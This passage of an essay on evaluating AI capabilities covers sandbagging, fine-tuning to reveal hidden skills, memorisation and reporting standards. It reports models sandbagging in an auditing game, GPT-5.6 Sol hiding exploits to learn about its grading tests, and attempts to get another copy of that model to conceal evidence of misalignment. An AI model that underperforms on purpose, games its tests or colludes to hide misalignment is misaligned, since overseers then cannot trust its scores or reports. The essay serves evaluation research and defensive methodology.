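An evaluator needs further assumptions to conclude that a model is not dangerous because one setup failed. Redwood Research divides these assumptions by whose behaviour the evaluator wants to bound. Human-bounding elicitation estimates what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do if deployment brought out behaviour that testing didn't, as could happen with a model that sandbags.

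The human bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the plausible example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. But four people with three days and no way to fine-tune the model don't represent an attacker who has the weights and months to work on them. The bound also assumes that the available methods stay the same. A developer that keeps its weights secure can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, and no red team can stand in for everyone who might work on it.

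Redwood Research considers two arguments about the model's own behaviour. One relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing. The developer has to list all the plausible reasons the model might underperform, show that helpful-only training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

Helpful-only training should work against a general reluctance to cause harm, because that reluctance would show up on many training tasks. It may not affect a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tests. The auditing game supports this distinction, since training the models to comply with harmful requests stopped the refusals but didn't restore any hidden performance. The developer therefore still has to argue that targeted sandbagging is unlikely. The evidence could be that the model can't think of sandbagging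 as a strategy, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones.

Redwood Research judged that models at the time could barely do this kind of deceptive reasoning. That is harder to assume now. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. This doesn't show that the model sandbagged, but a developer can no longer argue that such a model couldn't think of sandbagging. The other two kinds of evidence can also mislead. In the auditing game, the benign model Yew looked suspicious because it was weaker than the team expected, while Cedar, which was sandbagging on many tests, looked safe after the first phase.

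The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model for the specific capability, and it needs three conditions.

Training can remove a model's sandbagging on the test tasks only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Splitting the tasks randomly doesn't guarantee this when there are few of them. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five, where the second group includes a test of whether models collude. If a model sandbags only on that test, training on the first group wouldn't remove the sandbagging. This problem occurred with Oak, whose hacking score didn't improve after training on reasoning and programming. A model might also recognise that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them well in training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers.

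Next, the training has to penalise underperformance, so the demonstrations or grading must be good enough to distinguish the model's best work from worse work. Human demonstrations may not be good enough. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did, so an agent that learned to copy the humans might give up a strategy that suits it better.

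Finally, the training has to work. The password-locked experiments are fairly strong evidence that it does on short tasks with good demonstrations, but much weaker evidence for work that takes weeks, where a model might learn as it goes in ways that nobody trained directly. Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures like these than about a model interfering with its own training.

The evaluator has the most control over the first of the three conditions, and can improve it by training on tasks as close as possible to the test. This makes the training more likely to remove any sandbagging, but also more likely to teach the model something it couldn't do before.

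### Revealing a skill and teaching one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that whether training teaches a model a new capability or brings out an existing one doesn't depend simply on whether it uses demonstrations or rewards. Good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would never have produced, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common. The evaluator therefore has to look at how the improvement happened.

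The amount of information the model needed is one clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure it. They record how badly the model predicts each training answer the first time it sees it, just before learning from it. They then subtract how badly the finished model predicts the same number of new answers:

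excess description length = (sum of first-time losses) − n × (final loss on new examples)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions. A model that assigns a 25% probability to the correct answer has a loss of 2 bits, because −log₂ 0.25 = 2.

Two models might both start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish with a loss of 0.5 bits per question after training on 100 questions. The first model's loss drops abruptly after four questions, so its total is 4 × 2 + 96 × 0.5 = 56 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 = 50 leaves 6 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.25 bits, so its total is 125 bits, and subtracting the same 50 leaves 75. The two models have matching scores both before and after training, but the second absorbed more than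 twelve times as much information. This suggests that the first already had most of the skill, while the second had to learn it.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance, and sometimes required only one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many parameters were trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which leaves very little room to encode a new skill.

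These measures have practical problems. A model may spend its first few examples learning the answer format, which looks like a sudden improvement in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so comparisons should keep those the same. No fixed number of bits separates revealing a capability from teaching it.

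Even when training uses little data, the result isn't conclusive, because one example can contain the answer to the whole test. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe task, the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most models, including benign ones, reached nearly 100% after this training, but learning one winning sequence shows very little about their skill at the game.

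Testing on tasks unlike the training examples helps rule this out. When the blue team trained Cedar on a science question, its tic-tac-toe score rose by 41 points to 100%. The science transcript contained no winning moves, so the training must have brought out an ability that Cedar already had. Such transfer is good evidence that a model already had a skill, but it doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding it. The benign reference model also showed such transfer. Training it on a single programming transcript raised its score on a set of reasoning questions by 10 points, as much as training on those questions did.

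The evaluator can therefore run the same training on a comparable model that has no reason to sandbag, to check for the benign gains that misled the blue team. If the honest model gains 10 points and the suspect one gains 30, ordinary improvement probably explains about a third of the suspect model's gain. This comparison alone can't show whether training revealed a hidden capability or taught a new one, because the honest model may also have learned something new, and a stronger model may learn faster. It is most useful alongside the other two clues, because a large gain is hard to explain as teaching if it came from little data, carries over to different tasks, and doesn't appear in honest models.

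### Memorised tasks, overfitting and false successes

A model can also score well without the relevant ability if it saw the solutions during training and remembers them instead of working them out. METR looks for signs of this, such as long passages copied from a known solution, poor reasoning followed by a high score, or a finished program written straight out on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. An unusually high score isn't enough evidence on its own, since the model may just be good at that task. If there is evidence that memorisation significantly raised the score, the evaluator excludes the task and recalculates the weights of the others. If memorisation affects several tasks, the evaluator may need to write new ones.

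Overfitting to the development set can make the reported score too high or too low. If elicitation raises the development score from 30% to 60% but the test score from 30% to only 45%, reporting 60% would exaggerate the model's ability. But 45% may be too low, because some of the tuning may have made the agent worse at unfamiliar tasks. METR suggests testing a version that the evaluator has fitted less closely to the development set. If that version scores 52% on the test set, the extra tuning did some harm. With 100 tasks in each set, the difference between the final development and test scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small gap could be due to chance. The evaluator should also compare the starting scores, in case the test tasks are harder.

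Very uneven scores on one task are another warning sign. METR gives the example of an agent scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The agent may crash in some runs, the instructions may have two plausible readings, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Each cause affects the average differently, so the evaluator has to read both the good and the bad runs.

Some successes come from a fault in the task. METR's 2024 guidelines let evaluators alter and rerun such a task only if it has a clear bug, or if people who repeat it find it significantly easier than the original human baseline suggested. The rule is strict because a developer that wants a low score could otherwise dismiss successes as "spurious".

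METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. The three time horizons mentioned earlier each assume something different about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

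| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as the remaining runs predict |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | It would have succeeded |

If METR found all the cheating, the model's time horizon for honest work in this setup is probably between 11.3 and 270 hours. If METR missed some, even 11.3 hours could be too high. The range is too wide to rank the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

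The right treatment also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone estimating how well the model can develop software shouldn't credit it for stealing the expected answer, but an evaluator of its hacking ability might be quite interested that it could.

### When a taught skill should still count

Even if the evaluator is shown to have taught the model a skill, that skill may still belong in the score. If attackers could teach it too, it is part of the risk. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit an existing ability, but teaching a new one requires more information. Whether to count a taught skill therefore depends on whether the relevant attackers have that information.

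If an evaluator fine-tunes a public model on 300 solved hacking exercises from the internet, many attackers could do the same, so the higher score should count even if the model learned most of the skill from the exercises. If the evaluator instead used 300 demonstrations that virologists wrote for the purpose, the score is much more relevant to a state with its own virologists than to a person without any training. Someone who could write the demonstrations might not need the model. The score before fine-tuning is still the relevant one for users who can't fine-tune the model.

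An evaluator who can't tell whether training revealed a skill or taught it can still report the scores before and after training, along with the data, computing and expertise the training required. Readers can then judge which attackers could reproduce the result. Gains from memorised test answers or fixed winning moves shouldn't count as a capability available to any attacker, because they don't help with a new target.

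### What the report should record

Reporting standards already cover much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under the checklist, a report should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also include results under alternative conditions, predictions of near-term performance, and what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong. The checklist concerns how clearly a developer reports an evaluation, so a poor evaluation could still satisfy it.

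The checklist has no item for the order of the techniques, which readers need to interpret the gain from each one. A short log would be enough, such as the one below with invented entries.

| Stage, in order | Effort | Development score | Test score | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, plain prompt | 1 day | 30% | 31% | Starting point |
| Repairs to tools and scoring | 2 days | 44% | 43% | No faults in the last 30 failed runs |
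| Six prompts and two scaffolds | 4 days | 53% | 49% | The last three prompts added nothing |
| Fine-tuning on 40 demonstrations | 5 days | 62% | 56% | Access to the model ended |

To fill in the test column without tuning on the test set, the evaluator saves the setup from each stage and runs all the saved setups on the test tasks after tuning ends. The scores show how much of each gain carried over to new tasks. The evaluator shouldn't use these scores to pick a different final setup, since that would introduce the same bias as reporting the best of many prompts.

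How to read the final score depends on why elicitation stopped. Here, fine-tuning was still helping when access ended, so 56% is best read as a floor that others will probably exceed. If the score had stayed level through several more training runs, readers would have some reason to think this method had reached its limit.

Evaluators can make the log more credible by writing down their plan first. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends registering the goals, design and analysis before the evaluation, then recording and justifying any changes. Fixing every step in advance would be impractical when each stage depends on the failures in the one before, but the plan could set the budget for each method, the rule for moving on and the treatment of cheating runs. An evaluator who chose between 11.3 and 270 hours after seeing both would struggle to convince readers that the choice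 was neutral.

Some details could help attackers, and others are confidential. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party instead of publishing them, and including the third party's statement in the report. The report should also disclose who could influence its contents. METR states that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although the review did not change METR's conclusions.

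The log should end with a list of the methods the evaluator didn't try and who could use them. In the invented example, the evaluator might list reinforcement learning, which they couldn't try because the developer's service didn't accept custom scoring, but which an attacker with the weights could use. They might also list runs above 10 million tokens, which they skipped because of the cost, but which anyone with enough money could do.
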